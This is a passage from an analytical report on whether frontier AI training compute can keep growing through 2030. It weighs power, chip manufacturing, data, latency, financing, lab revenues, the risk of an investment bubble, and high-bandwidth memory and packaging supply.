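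Efficiency starts to fall much earlier, at around 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP. Multiplying two square matrices with d rows each takes about 2d³ operations but moves only about 3d² numbers in and out of memory. If d halves, the arithmetic falls by a factor of eight but the memory traffic falls only by a factor of four. Larger clusters cut the matrices into smaller pieces, and eventually the chips spend more time fetching numbers than multiplying them. A developer can go past this point, but the chips will sit idle part of the time.

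These estimates come from a theoretical model, since an experiment would have needed millions of chips. *Data movement limits to frontier model training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024), which presents the model, puts the two limits at about 10²⁸ and 10³¹ FLOP, half the figures in Epoch AI's article about it. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph expect their simplifications to make the results too optimistic, if anything. Newer chips do not automatically help. The H100 reaches its efficiency limit at a smaller scale than its predecessor, the A100, because its arithmetic sped up more than its memory and network did.

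The most promising remedy is a larger batch, which means fewer steps. With the number of layers fixed, doubling the batch doubles the size of the model that fits into three months and quadruples the compute. Beyond a certain size, though, adding tokens to a batch hardly improves the update. Epoch AI assumed that this critical size grows with the cube root of the number of parameters. Zhang and colleagues, in a paper that appeared only days before the article, found faster growth:

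batch size = 17.75 × (training tokens)^0.47

For a run with 300 trillion tokens, this formula allows batches of about 110 million tokens. When the model includes the formula, efficiency starts to fall at 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP, 150 times the previous threshold.

Shallower models would also help, since fewer layers mean fewer exchanges, but researchers have published little about how deep a large model needs to be. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph calculate that specialised high-bandwidth connections already on sale in 2024 would keep runs efficient up to about 10³⁰ FLOP. They doubt that better connections could ever add more than a factor of 100. Latency has improved less since 2017 than any other relevant measure of chip performance. Reinforcement learning also eases the problem, because much of its compute goes into generating answers, which separate sites can do without synchronising at every step.

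Grok 4 was trained with about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, one-fortieth of 2 × 10²⁸. If the record for training compute grew 5x a year from mid-2025, it would reach 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP in late 2027. At 2.5x a year, it would get there in mid-2029. Any developer heading for 10²⁹ FLOP will therefore find out before 2030 whether the remedies work.

The 2024 study put its latency ceiling at 3 × 10³⁰ to 1 × 10³² FLOP, partly because it allowed for runs of up to nine months and batches of 60 million tokens, the size GPT-4 reportedly used. It did not model the loss of efficiency that begins below that ceiling. Epoch AI acknowledged in a note that, on the hardware of the time, memory traffic would probably limit training before latency did. This matters because 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP is ten times the scale at which efficiency starts to fall in the baseline model. If utilization dropped by half, the run would need twice the chips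 and about twice the power. Longer runs and larger batches would reduce the penalty by an uncertain amount.

### How the ceilings combine

The table compares the four results. Its last column gives Epoch AI's median for chips and the geometric midpoint of the range for the other three.

| Constraint | Supply in 2030 | Largest run, 80% range (FLOP) | Middle value (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power | 2–45 GW for one run | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ | 2 × 10²⁹ |
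| Chip manufacturing | 20–400 million H100e for one run | 1 × 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ | 9 × 10²⁹ |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² | 3 × 10³⁰ |
| Latency | up to nine months of training steps | 3 × 10³⁰ to 1 × 10³² | 2 × 10³¹ |

Power has the lowest middle value, which matches the study's overall result of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP. But the ranges overlap, so in some cases chips or data would set the limit instead. If each range describes a lognormal distribution and the four ceilings vary independently, a rough calculation shows that power allows a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP in half of all cases, chips in about 84%, data in about 82% and latency in nearly all. All four allow it in only about a third of cases, and the median of the combined limit is about 1 × 10²⁹ FLOP. If the ceilings rose and fell together perfectly, the run would be possible in half of all cases.

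Neither figure quite justifies calling such a run "likely" feasible, as Epoch AI does. Its researchers chose that word because they consider their inputs conservative, and for power they have a good argument. They took growth rates from forecasts by utilities and analysts, which may be well below what a determined buyer could achieve. Paying for new gas plants would have added only about 20% to the cost of the chips in 2024, rising to 40% by 2030. The researchers left this option out because grid connections and transmission lines take so long to build. Their ceilings for power and chips therefore reflect expected construction more than what is physically possible, and a scenario with a run of 5 × 10²⁹ FLOP in 2030 does not contradict them.

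The study correlates some of its inputs. It links growth in power capacity to growth in chip production, with a correlation of 0.5, on the grounds that whoever invests heavily in one will invest in the other. It also links the stocks of text, images and video, but lists no correlation between data and power or chips. Two of the correlations seem to have the wrong sign. They make training runs longer when power or chips grow faster, but the study's stated reason is that developers short of either would train for longer. A negative sign would narrow the ranges for both power and chips.

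A bigger weakness is the study's assumption about how much of the supply goes to one run. Its best guess is 26%, which assumes that the largest company has a third of all AI capacity and uses 80% of that for the run. By Epoch AI's own later figures, a frontier run in 2025 used about 2.5% of installed capacity, and inference took 60–80% of the compute at large developers. If the largest company put 30% of its capacity into one run, the share would be 10%, and the study's middle estimate for the power limit would fall to about 8 × 10²⁸ FLOP.

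The case for 80% is also partly circular. It assumes that training compute grows 4x a year, so that serving last year's models needs only a fraction of this year's chips. At 2.5x a year, the same reasoning gives 60%. Epoch AI answers that a company can use a new cluster for training first and turn it over to customers later. That is possible, but it is expensive because customers are already waiting for capacity.

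Total training compute is also proportional to run length, so a two-month run performs a third as much computation as a six-month run on the same chips. Epoch AI found that training times for the largest language models had grown about 1.4x a year since 2020, fast enough to reach nine months around 2027, but *AI in 2030* cites reports that they have settled at about two months.

### From feasible to expected

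*AI in 2030* makes a stronger claim than the 2024 study did. Epoch AI now assumes growth will continue unless there is a compelling reason for it to stop. The researchers found no such reason, so they think present trends will most likely continue for the most part. Training compute would then grow 4–5x a year and reach about 10²⁹ FLOP by 2030, some 1,000 times the largest runs they considered. A run of that size would need about 10 GW of power and around $200 billion of hardware. The researchers say compute can stay on this trend "as long as investment keeps growing".

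Starting from Grok 4, which was released after the 2024 study, training compute would need to grow only 2.9x a year to reach 10²⁹ FLOP in mid-2030, or 3.3x a year to reach the 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP that the study found feasible. At 5x a year, the largest run in mid-2030 would be eight times that feasible size and near the top of the range that the study estimated power supply would allow. A scenario writer who assumes 5x annual growth therefore cannot cite the study as evidence that physical constraints allow it.

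Bengio and colleagues, in the 2026 *International AI Safety Report*, also judge that exponential growth in compute is technically feasible until around 2030, but they rely on existing analyses of the constraints rather than their own calculations. The report includes forecasts suggesting that the largest training runs could grow 125-fold by 2030 without meeting hard limits in energy, chips or data, whereas growth at the recent rate of 5x a year would be about 3,000-fold. Starting from Grok 4's training compute, 125-fold growth gives about 6 × 10²⁸ FLOP and 3,000-fold growth gives 1.5 × 10³⁰, with the 2024 study's result in between. Growing 125-fold over five years means growing 2.6x a year, so the forecasts do not support the claim that growth can continue at current rates.

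The Safety Report is also less confident than Epoch AI about the outcome. It lists whether energy production, chip manufacturing and capital spending can keep pace among the gaps in the evidence. It uses scenarios from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, to illustrate the range of paths it considers plausible. Compute and data meet no substantial limits before 2030 in the scenario where progress continues, but in the one where it slows, bottlenecks occur at the same time as investors see falling returns.

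Separate ceilings make it hard to represent a shock that hits several inputs at once. A war over Taiwan would stop most production of advanced AI chips and could frighten investors and interrupt energy supplies in the same month. A financial crisis would cut orders for chips, power plants and data centers together. Epoch AI names regulation, an economic downturn and war as events that could break the investment trend, but does not assign them probabilities or include them in its projection. Even a small annual risk adds up over time. If, for illustration, an event that halts construction had a 5% chance of happening each year, the chance of at least one within five years would be 23%.

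The 2024 study did not assess willingness to pay. Epoch AI argued only that spending on this scale was plausible, because the world pays about $60 trillion a year for labour, and AI that could do even part of that work would justify investments of trillions. Bengio and colleagues call investments of hundreds of billions of dollars a bet on uncertain returns. They warn that companies may cut their spending sharply if the revenue does not arrive. Training compute would then stop growing 5x a year, even if there were enough power, chips and data to continue.

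## Whether the money can keep growing

A frontier training run once cost tens of millions of dollars. According to Longterm Wiki, an earlier Epoch AI analysis projected that the cost would pass $1 billion by 2027. Later figures allow a rough check of that projection. OpenAI reportedly paid $16 billion for cloud compute in 2025, and Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's capacity grew from about 400,000 to 1.7 million H100e over the year. Dividing the bill by the average capacity gives about $15,000 per H100e per year. At that price, Grok 4's training compute, equal to 160,000 H100e running for 90 days, would have cost about $600 million.

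If a dollar buys 30% more computing power each year, a run on the 5x trend would cost about $9 billion in mid-2027 and $500 billion in mid-2030. At 2.5x a year, the costs would be about $2 billion and $16 billion. These sums cover only the final run. A lab also pays for experiments, failed runs and the chips that serve its customers.

### Capital spending by the largest technology companies

A few technology companies provide most of the money for data centers, using part of the capacity themselves and renting out the rest. *The Epoch Brief* (2026), Epoch AI's June newsletter, projects that the largest cloud companies' capex will be $770 billion in 2026 and more than $1 trillion in 2027. Their first-quarter capex was $156.1 billion, compared with a projected $155.1 billion.

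*Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta together spent over $210 billion on capital expenditure in the third quarter, 84% more than a year earlier. They expect to spend $720–740 billion in the whole of 2026. The paper's figures imply about $250 billion for 2024, so spending has grown roughly 70% a year for two years. Microsoft lowered its 2026 forecast by $5 billion, but it blamed late deliveries of capacity by other companies, not a lack of money.

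For 2027, Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" and Google's parent Alphabet expects a significant increase. Fitzgerald thinks a combined $1 trillion is likely. That would be a slowdown, at 37% more than the $730 billion expected for 2026. With price-performance improving 30–45% a year, $1 trillion would buy 1.8 to 2 times as much new compute as in 2026, short of the recent 2.5x trend. Another year of 70% growth would bring the four companies' spending to $1.24 trillion. Bank of America's estimate for 2027 goes up to $1.163 trillion, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema*.

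The companies used to pay for this spending out of earnings. Their combined free cash flow, the cash from operations minus capex, was $62 billion over the latest twelve months, down from $209 billion a year earlier. Free cash flow was negative at Amazon, Google and Meta in the third quarter. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* had projected in June that capex at these four companies and Oracle would overtake their operating cash flow that quarter. The five companies sold $218 billion of investment-grade bonds in the first nine months of 2026, LaC News24 reports.

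Bank of America expects capex to exceed operating cash flow by about $163 billion in 2027. Its forecasts imply operating cash flow of about $1 trillion, enough to pay for 86% of the capex. Lenders can probably cover the rest. But if capex grew 70% again in 2028 and operating cash flow grew 20%, the shortfall that year would be almost $800 billion.

Capex also leaves out some of the money companies have committed to spend. Meta, for example, is funding 20% of the $41 billion cost of data centers in Louisiana and Texas and will pay rent on them from 2028 and 2029. Alphabet had $924 billion of future purchase commitments at the end of September, plus $152 billion of leases that had not yet begun and other obligations. Such contracts make a sudden stop less likely, but companies would also keep paying for a while after demand fell.

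### What the labs spend and earn

Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's spending on compute was growing 4x a year and OpenAI's 3x. Anthropic spent $433 million in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer*, OpenAI has committed to about $50 billion for 2026, which its president, Greg Brockman, testified was triple the 2025 figure.

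Spending growth is only a rough guide to compute growth. Better chips provide more compute per dollar, but rental prices for AI chips rose about 30% in the first months of 2026. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth* reports that Anthropic's third-quarter costs included $5 billion of capacity under short-term commitments. According to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, Anthropic concedes that such capacity "currently costs significantly more" than compute under its long contracts.

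OpenAI plans further growth on a similar scale. It had 1.9 GW of data center capacity at the end of 2025. Outside forecasters expect it to have 5–6 GW at the end of 2026, and its internal forecast for 2027 is a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts. Epoch AI estimates that a typical 1 GW AI data center costs $38 billion to build and equip. At that cost, if OpenAI goes from 5.5 GW to 12 GW in 2027, somebody has to invest about $250 billion for that one customer.

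Revenue is growing quickly too, though less quickly than it was. Nolan reports that Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. Quarter-over-quarter growth fell from 144% to 47%, but even 47% a quarter would multiply revenue by 4.7 in a year. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* reports that Anthropic earned $0.40 in revenue for each dollar it spent on compute in early 2025 and $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026. That fell to about $1.70 in the third quarter because compute costs rose faster than revenue. Anthropic also went from an operating profit of $974 million to an operating loss of $567 million, partly because of $2 billion in charges for a program that matches employees' donations.

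The much larger net losses in the headlines are a poor measure of whether Anthropic can pay for compute. It lost $80.7 billion in the first half of 2026, but $72.4 billion of that came from the rising value of convertible notes (loans that investors can exchange for shares) and similar instruments. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* explains that accounting rules treat the noteholders' gain as a loss to Anthropic, although no cash leaves the company.

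Until Anthropic filed its prospectus in October 2026, outsiders relied mostly on run rates, usually a recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve. OpenAI and Anthropic calculate revenue slightly differently, as Neowin's *Anthropic's revenue run-rate surges to $30B, surpassing OpenAI* points out. The filing supports Anthropic's reported run rate, which was more than $47 billion by May. Its second-quarter revenue was $11.6 billion, or about $46 billion a year. OpenAI has published no comparable accounts. Its annualized revenue had passed $25 billion by February 2026, when Anthropic's was still lower.

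Investors cannot tell from a company's accounts how long its customers will stay. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* gives Anthropic's net revenue retention as about 900%, which means that existing customers were spending roughly nine times as much as a year before. But *7 figures to figure out Anthropic's business*, by Muppidi and Hirsch, reports that five customers brought in about a quarter of revenue and that many customers can reduce or cancel their spending at any time. Price cuts and discounts also reduced revenue growth between the second and third quarters by about $600 million. Some revenue may come from developers who use Claude's output to train competing models, a practice Anthropic is trying to limit.

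### How suppliers help labs borrow

Anthropic has committed to spend $895.4 billion, nearly all of it on compute and infrastructure, under contracts that run as late as 2045. Tom's Hardware estimates that the five largest deals will cost an average of $103 billion a year once the capacity arrives. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue is equivalent to $68 billion a year. Revenue would pass $103 billion a year within two quarters if it kept growing 47% a quarter, or in about a year if it grew 50% a year. Anthropic also has to pay for salaries and many smaller contracts.

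Shareholders have provided much of the money so far. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still held $131 billion. In November, the company offered 801 million new shares at $70 to $78 each (Anthropic, *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement*, 2026). Selling them all at those prices would raise $56–63 billion before fees. That and its existing cash would cover less than a quarter of the commitments.

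Debt can fund more infrastructure than a company's current revenue could. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces a $50 billion infrastructure project that Anthropic announced in November 2025, when its annualized revenue was below $9 billion. Lenders have since committed nearly $50 billion, most of it before Anthropic's revenue surged.

The larger deal pays for more than 1 GW of Google's TPU chips. A separate company set up for this purpose borrows up to $34.5 billion, buys the chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's lease payments go towards interest and repayment. If Anthropic stops paying, the lenders have a claim on the chips, and Broadcom, which earns money from every TPU, covers most of what is still owed. Broadcom's promise applies to $30 billion of the debt, of which $24 billion carries 5.75% interest. Lenders of the remaining $4.5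 billion have no such promise, are repaid last and charge 8.5%.

A similar arrangement pays for the buildings. Developers borrowed $15.2 billion to build five data centers with 1.43 GW of capacity. The cloud company Fluidstack rents them on Anthropic's behalf, and Google has promised to cover part of the losses if Fluidstack stops paying.

Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier compute growth. The case is persuasive for 2027, because lenders agreed to these terms when Anthropic was far smaller, but it is weaker for later years. Broadcom and its partners want to extend the scheme to more than 20 GW of data centers by 2028, which would cost about $760 billion at $38 billion per gigawatt. Suppliers can support one customer in trouble, but a general fall in demand would hit all their customers at once. It would also reduce the suppliers' own sales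 and the resale value of the chips, leaving lenders least protected when borrowers were most likely to default.

### Taking a larger share of the world's chips

Labs have been able to grow faster than total chip spending because others were using much of the world's compute. Josh You of Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that OpenAI used 10–15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15–20%. Even the five labs with the most compute, including those inside Google and Meta, together probably used less than half. The rest ran systems such as recommendation systems, image and video models, and smaller companies' language models.

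In the example of two labs that together start with 20% of the world's compute and grow 4x a year while the total grows 3x, the labs need almost five years to reach 80%. Josh You calls this a naive illustration, and the real limit would come earlier because other labs are expanding too and the world's stock grew only 2.6x in the year to mid-2026. At that rate, the two labs' share would double in 1.6 years and reach 80% early in 2029. Five labs that already held half the world's compute would reach 100% in less than two years.

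Much of the remaining compute is committed under long-term contracts, but labs can buy some of it out. In 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data center and part of Colossus 2 for up to $15 billion a year, almost as much as OpenAI spent on compute in 2025.

Once the labs have taken most of the world's compute, keeping their growth at 4x requires chip makers to increase yearly additions 4x as well. Josh You uses an improvement in price-performance of about 30% a year, so spending has to grow by

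4 / 1.3 ≈ 3.1x a year.

He estimates AI capex at perhaps $1 trillion in 2027, which is almost 1% of the world's yearly output and about 3% of US output. The table extends this estimate by two years and holds world output constant.

| Growth in yearly additions | Growth in spending needed | Spending in 2028 | Spending in 2029 | Share of world output in 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3x | none | $1.0 trillion | $1.0 trillion | about 1% |
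| 2.5x | 1.9x | $1.9 trillion | $3.7 trillion | over 3% |
| 4x | 3.1x | $3.1 trillion | $9.5 trillion | 8–9% |

If price-performance keeps improving 45% a year, as it has since 2023, the figure in the bottom row would reach $7.6 trillion in 2029. The first year of faster growth would require a larger increase in spending than the table suggests. If the world's stock of compute has been growing 2.6x a year, growing it 4x the next year would mean adding almost five times as much compute as the year before, which would take about 3.8 times the spending.

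A bill of $9.5 trillion is about a sixth of what the world pays for labour each year. Josh You thinks such growth would be feasible only if AI were already accelerating the economy dramatically. A scenario writer may assume that, but then the rapid growth in compute is a result of transformative AI and cannot explain how it first arrived. Systems built with the compute of 2027 or 2028 would have to start the acceleration.

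Growth of 2.5x a year is easier to pay for, but only for a few more years. Spending would have to almost double each year, reaching about $7 trillion by 2030. If spending levelled off, the labs could still improve their models by finding more efficient training methods.

### Training, experiments and customers

A lab's total compute can grow without its largest training run growing, because training competes with other uses. Anthropic's prospectus shows how the company divided its $8.95 billion compute bill in the first half of 2026. Tom's Hardware calculates that serving paying customers took $2.4 billion, or 27%, down from 44% a year earlier. Free access to Claude took at most 7%. At least 66% went to training, research and Anthropic's own use of Claude.

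That seems to contradict Epoch AI's figure of 60–80% of compute for inference at large developers, but the categories differ. When Anthropic's engineers use Claude to write code, or when a model generates millions of attempted solutions during reinforcement learning, the chips perform inference, but the company can record the cost as research. Cloud companies also run some of Anthropic's models for their own customers on chips that aren't included in Anthropic's totals. Epoch AI estimates that including them would add about 25% to Anthropic's compute.

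Final training runs use less than half of the compute that labs devote to research and development, according to an Epoch AI analysis from March 2026, listed in *Our latest work*. If that holds for Anthropic, and research and development takes two thirds of its compute, final runs get less than a third of the total. The rest of the research compute goes to experiments, to generating data and, increasingly, to AI agents that help with the research. Epoch AI finds that the use of coding agents by OpenAI's researchers, valued at the prices customers pay, has recently been doubling about once a month. A lab that wanted a much larger run could cut back these other uses for a few months, but that would slow the research it needs for its next models.

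Growing demand from customers could take chips away from all of this. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) compares growth in the number of tokens customers want with growth in the number chips can produce. To estimate supply, Emberson and Sevilla modelled how fast Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 chips, about 40% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, could run the open model Kimi K2.6. At each stage of answering a request, a chip must do arithmetic and move data in and out of memory, and the slower of the two determines its speed. After adjusting their calculations to match 111 test runs, they estimated that these chips could produce 20 billion tokens a second in reply to short requests, but only 500 million for requests that include 128,000 tokens of text. They estimated that this capacity was growing 3.4x a year.

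Demand is harder to measure. One estimate assumes that there are 30 million software engineers worldwide, that 47% of them use AI every day, and that each of those uses either the amount reported at Meta or the maximum allowed to some engineers at Apple. The result is 200 million to 4 billion tokens a second, and the upper figure exceeds what the chips could supply for long requests. For growth, the same analysis uses the number of tokens that Google processes and an estimate for all providers together, both of which had risen about 10x in a year.

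These growth figures, though, count tokens that companies processed, which can't exceed what the available chips can produce. If the number of tokens rose 10x while capacity for a fixed model rose 3.4x, most of the difference must have come from smaller or more efficient models, or from chips that had been idle. The tenfold increase therefore can't be compared directly with the supply of chips. Emberson and Sevilla also warn that they don't know the size of the models that processed the tokens.

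Newer evidence points to a smaller gap. Google's models were processing almost 32 billion tokens a minute in the third quarter of 2026, four times as many as a year earlier, according to ynet's *אלפבית פספסה התחזיות לרבעון ושרפה מזומנים בקצב גבוה*. That figure probably covers only some of Google's services, because in May Epoch AI cited 1.2 billion a second, or 72 billion a minute, across all of them. Over about the same year, the world's capacity to run agents that keep long records in memory grew 4.6x. Prices are better evidence of a shortage, and chip rental prices rose during 2026. Anthropic also told investors that demand for its services had consistently exceeded its available compute.

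A compute shortage can help pay for growth, because a lab with more demand than it can serve can charge high prices and borrow against future revenue. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic kept about 85 cents of each dollar of revenue after the cost of serving customers, which helped pay for research. But that margin also makes it tempting to use chips for customers instead of training. Each dollar of compute for paying customers brought in almost $7, so every chip reserved for training meant lost sales, at least while customers were waiting.

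So far, the share of Anthropic's compute used to serve customers has fallen, even as sales surged. Competition may explain why. As Mowshowitz reads the prospectus, Anthropic's core plan is to have AI improve AI, and it expects to lose to its rivals if that plan fails. There are no comparable accounts for OpenAI, and the pressure to move compute from training to serving could grow once payments on the large contracts fall due. If a lab's total compute grew 4x a year but the share for training halved over two years, training compute would grow only 2.8x a year.

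### Whether AI spending is a bubble

In a bubble, investors pay for capacity that future revenue cannot justify, and spending collapses when they notice. AI investment is large enough that a collapse would affect much more than the AI industry. It contributed about one percentage point to US economic growth in the first three quarters of 2025, according to a Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis estimate that Epoch AI cites. That was more than technology investment contributed at the height of the dot-com boom.

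Those who see a bubble point to the mismatch between fixed costs and uncertain income. Kahn (2026) stresses in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic has to pay for much of its compute whether or not it can use it, while its customers can leave. The research firm Gartner estimates that more than $3.5 trillion of AI infrastructure spending could lose value by 2030 if revenue disappoints, according to The Business Times' *AI spending fears threaten to swamp Big Tech's strong earnings*. Shareholders have already become less patient. When Meta raised its future spending commitments by $125 billion to $825 billion in October 2026, its shares fell 6.1% in a day and the cost of insuring its debt hit a record. Some of the industry's money also circulates among the same companies. Amazon and Google invest in Anthropic, sell it compute and resell its models,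 so the money they invest can come back to them as revenue.

An older version of the argument held that labs lost money on every customer. *This Is How Much Anthropic and Cursor Spend On Amazon Web Services*, from Where's Your Ed At, a newsletter critical of the AI industry, used Anthropic's cloud bills to argue that compute costs only kept rising and that labs were having to raise prices they had previously subsidised. Costs have kept rising, but Anthropic's revenue rose about 14-fold between the first halves of 2025 and 2026 while its compute bill rose less than fourfold, and the company has since cut prices. The sceptics now have a better case about the size of future commitments than about the cost of serving today's customers.

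Cloud revenue, however, is growing along with capex. ynet reports that Google Cloud's revenue rose 103% in a year to $30.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026, while Microsoft's Azure grew 48% to $33.2 billion. Amazon expects its cloud revenue to grow more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028. In April, Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) found that even record capex was not buying enough compute to meet demand.

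Spending too little is also risky. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, complained in December 2025 that some rivals were taking too much risk, and in February he said Anthropic was spending somewhat less than others. In *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors*, taekim argued that Anthropic would suffer for having underestimated demand. Anthropic's expensive short-term compute in the third quarter suggests this was at least partly right. Labs order much of their capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, and demand can grow tenfold in a year, so a cautious forecast can be as far off as an overly optimistic one.

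To justify the spending, companies would need to earn roughly $230 billion a year from each $1 trillion they invest. Alphabet puts about 65% of its infrastructure spending into servers and networking equipment, which it expects to last six years, and the rest into data centers. With that split, and if data centers last twenty years, a $1 trillion investment loses about $125 billion of value a year. Running the sites costs about $25 billion a year, and investors who want an 8% return need another $80 billion. If servers lasted only three years, companies would need to earn about $340 billion a year.

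On the six-year assumption, the four companies' combined capex of $1.73 trillion for 2026 and 2027 would require about $400 billion a year. Anthropic and OpenAI now spend about $90 billion a year on compute. If that spending kept growing 3–4x a year, it would reach the required amount in little more than a year. The labs don't have to cover all of it, since some of the capex pays for Amazon's warehouses, ordinary cloud services and the companies' own products. But they can keep spending at that level only if their customers provide the money. Epoch AI's *An update on AI's most important number* describes a natural expectation for lab revenue, in which growth slows from 3x a year to 2x and then to 50%. On that path, Anthropic's revenue alone, starting from $68 billion a year, would pass $400 billion in late 2028. If its growth dropped to 50% a year immediately, its revenue would be about $150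 billion by then.

The spending planned up to 2027 therefore looks defensible if revenue keeps growing at near its recent pace, but it leaves little room for a sharp slowdown. The $3.7 trillion needed in 2029 to keep yearly additions growing 2.5x is much harder to justify, because on the same assumptions that year's investment alone would have to earn about $850 billion a year.

Even a crash in spending would only slow the growth of compute. If yearly additions to the world's stock had been growing 2.5x a year and spending then halved, the stock would still grow by almost 40% in the following year. Rental prices would probably fall as customers cancelled contracts, so a lab that still had cash could afford a larger training run than it could during the shortage.

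## Whether enough chips and memory can be made

When chip factories are running at full capacity, extra spending mostly raises prices until new factories open. This has happened with memory. JP Morgan expects DRAM, the working memory in computers and phones, to cost five times as much at the end of 2026 as in 2024, according to Engadget's *There is no end in sight for the GPU supply problem* (2026).

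### From silicon wafer to AI chip

Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon design most AI chips and pay other companies to make them. Production has three stages, each with its own factories.

The first step is making logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the arithmetic. TSMC prints circuits onto silicon wafers and cuts the wafers into dies. Today's AI chips need its most advanced processes, known as 3 to 5 nanometres (nm), and TSMC has about 90% of the world's capacity for them. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines these processes require.

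The second stage is making high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of DRAM dies that hold the data a chip is working on and deliver it to the logic die at high speed. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make nearly all of it.

In the third stage, advanced packaging, TSMC mounts logic dies and HBM stacks side by side on a thin layer of silicon wiring. TSMC calls the process CoWoS, short for chip-on-wafer-on-substrate. Conventional packaging cannot fit enough connections between the parts.

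Epoch AI estimates that TSMC makes a chip's logic dies about 16 weeks before the chip ships and packages them about 8 weeks before, so even a factory with spare capacity needs around four months to fill an order. Adding capacity takes much longer, and the time differs by stage. TSMC raised its packaging capacity from roughly 15,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to 70,000 two years later, but a new $13 billion plant from the memory maker SK Hynix will not start operating until 2030, according to Root.cz's *Nedostatek pamětí může trvat až do roku 2030, říká výrobce SK Hynix* (2026).

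### Which limits money can relieve quickly

Epoch AI compared the four designers' use with the world's supply to find out which stage limited production in 2025. It estimated that supply at about 3.3 million advanced logic wafers, 600,000 packaging wafers and $32 billion of HBM. The four designers used over 90% of the packaging and HBM but only about 12% of the logic.

Most of the remaining logic wafers went into phones, PCs and networking equipment. A designer who needs more logic dies can outbid the makers of those products for existing capacity, which takes months. There were few other buyers of packaging and HBM left to outbid, so output could grow only as fast as manufacturers added capacity.

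Packaging was the tighter limit until early 2025. It then eased as TSMC expanded, and the four designers' share fell to 80–85%, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026). HBM became the main bottleneck. Epoch AI expects advanced logic to become a more serious bottleneck over the next few years, partly because Nvidia's Rubin chips need the 3 nm process. If AI chips' use of logic wafers doubled every year, it would rise from 12% to 96% of 2025's output in three years.

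Memory makers can also increase HBM output without a new factory by converting lines that make ordinary DRAM, and they have a reason to because HBM sells for about 30% more. Engadget reports that a Samsung executive expects HBM to rise from 20% of DRAM production in 2026 to nearly 30% in 2027, and that some forecasts put it at almost 40% by 2029. At those shares, conversion alone would raise HBM output by about half in 2027 but by only about another third over the following two years. AI data centers already use roughly 70% of the world's DRAM, counting the ordinary memory in their servers, so little is left to take from other buyers.

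### The memory shortage

Memory is the most expensive part of an AI chip. Epoch AI calculates that high-bandwidth memory (HBM) rose from 52% of component costs at the start of 2024 to 63% at the end of 2025, while logic dies stayed at 13–14%. The four designers' total spending on components grew from $22 billion to $52 billion. HBM accounted for about $20 billion of that increase, partly because newer chips carry more memory. Nvidia's B300 has 288 gigabytes, twice as much as the H200.

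Higher memory prices alone would not stop compute growth. Buyers spent about $196 billion on AI chips in 2025, based on prices and sales in Epoch AI's data, and components made up only about a quarter of that. If HBM had cost twice as much and chip designers had passed on the whole increase, chip prices would have risen by about a sixth. The limit on how much memory factories can produce is a bigger problem.

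All three manufacturers expect shortages to last. Micron's chief executive expects supply to be "much tighter in calendar 2027 and 2028" than in 2026, Engadget reports. Samsung has sold its entire 2027 output of HBM4, its current generation. It expects the shortage to worsen in 2027 and continue through 2028, according to *Тотальный дефицит памяти продолжится не менее двух лет* (2026), from the Russian technology site CNews. Later HBM generations have larger dies with more layers, so they need more manufacturing capacity. SK Hynix expects demand to exceed supply through 2030, according to *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says* (Ganglani, 2026).

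TechRadar's *RAM 'demand exceeding supply to persist through 2030' warns SK Hynix* (2026) points out that memory makers have an interest in forecasting a lasting shortage, because they need to reassure investors that AI isn't a bubble. Samsung's third-quarter operating profit was almost nine times that of a year earlier, and profits on that scale encourage every manufacturer to expand. Investors fear that this will lead to a glut, according to Wang's *Memory shortage could turn into a glut by 2028 as chipmakers expand* (2026). Howell's *Beyond the Memory Cycle* (2026) also raises the risk of overcapacity.

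Contracts are better evidence than either side's forecasts. SK Hynix has signed long-term agreements for more than half of its planned capacity in 2027 and 2028, and Samsung's agreements cover 60–70% of its capacity. Some customers have reportedly offered to pay for SK Hynix's new production lines and lithography machines. These agreements and offers indicate that a shortage in 2027 is very likely. They are much weaker evidence about 2029 and 2030, when more new plants should be running and demand will depend on whether AI spending has continued to grow.

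### Compute per dollar and per watt

The 45% annual rise in performance per dollar since 2023 is 49% after adjusting for inflation, with a 90% interval of 36% to 66%, according to Epoch AI. Most of the gain comes from new chip generations. In 2025 dollars, Nvidia's GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as its P100 did in 2016 but performs about 200 times as well. Since the early 2010s, performance per dollar has risen 32% a year, doubling roughly every 2.5 years, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026). The recent rate is faster partly because it includes the jump to Blackwell.

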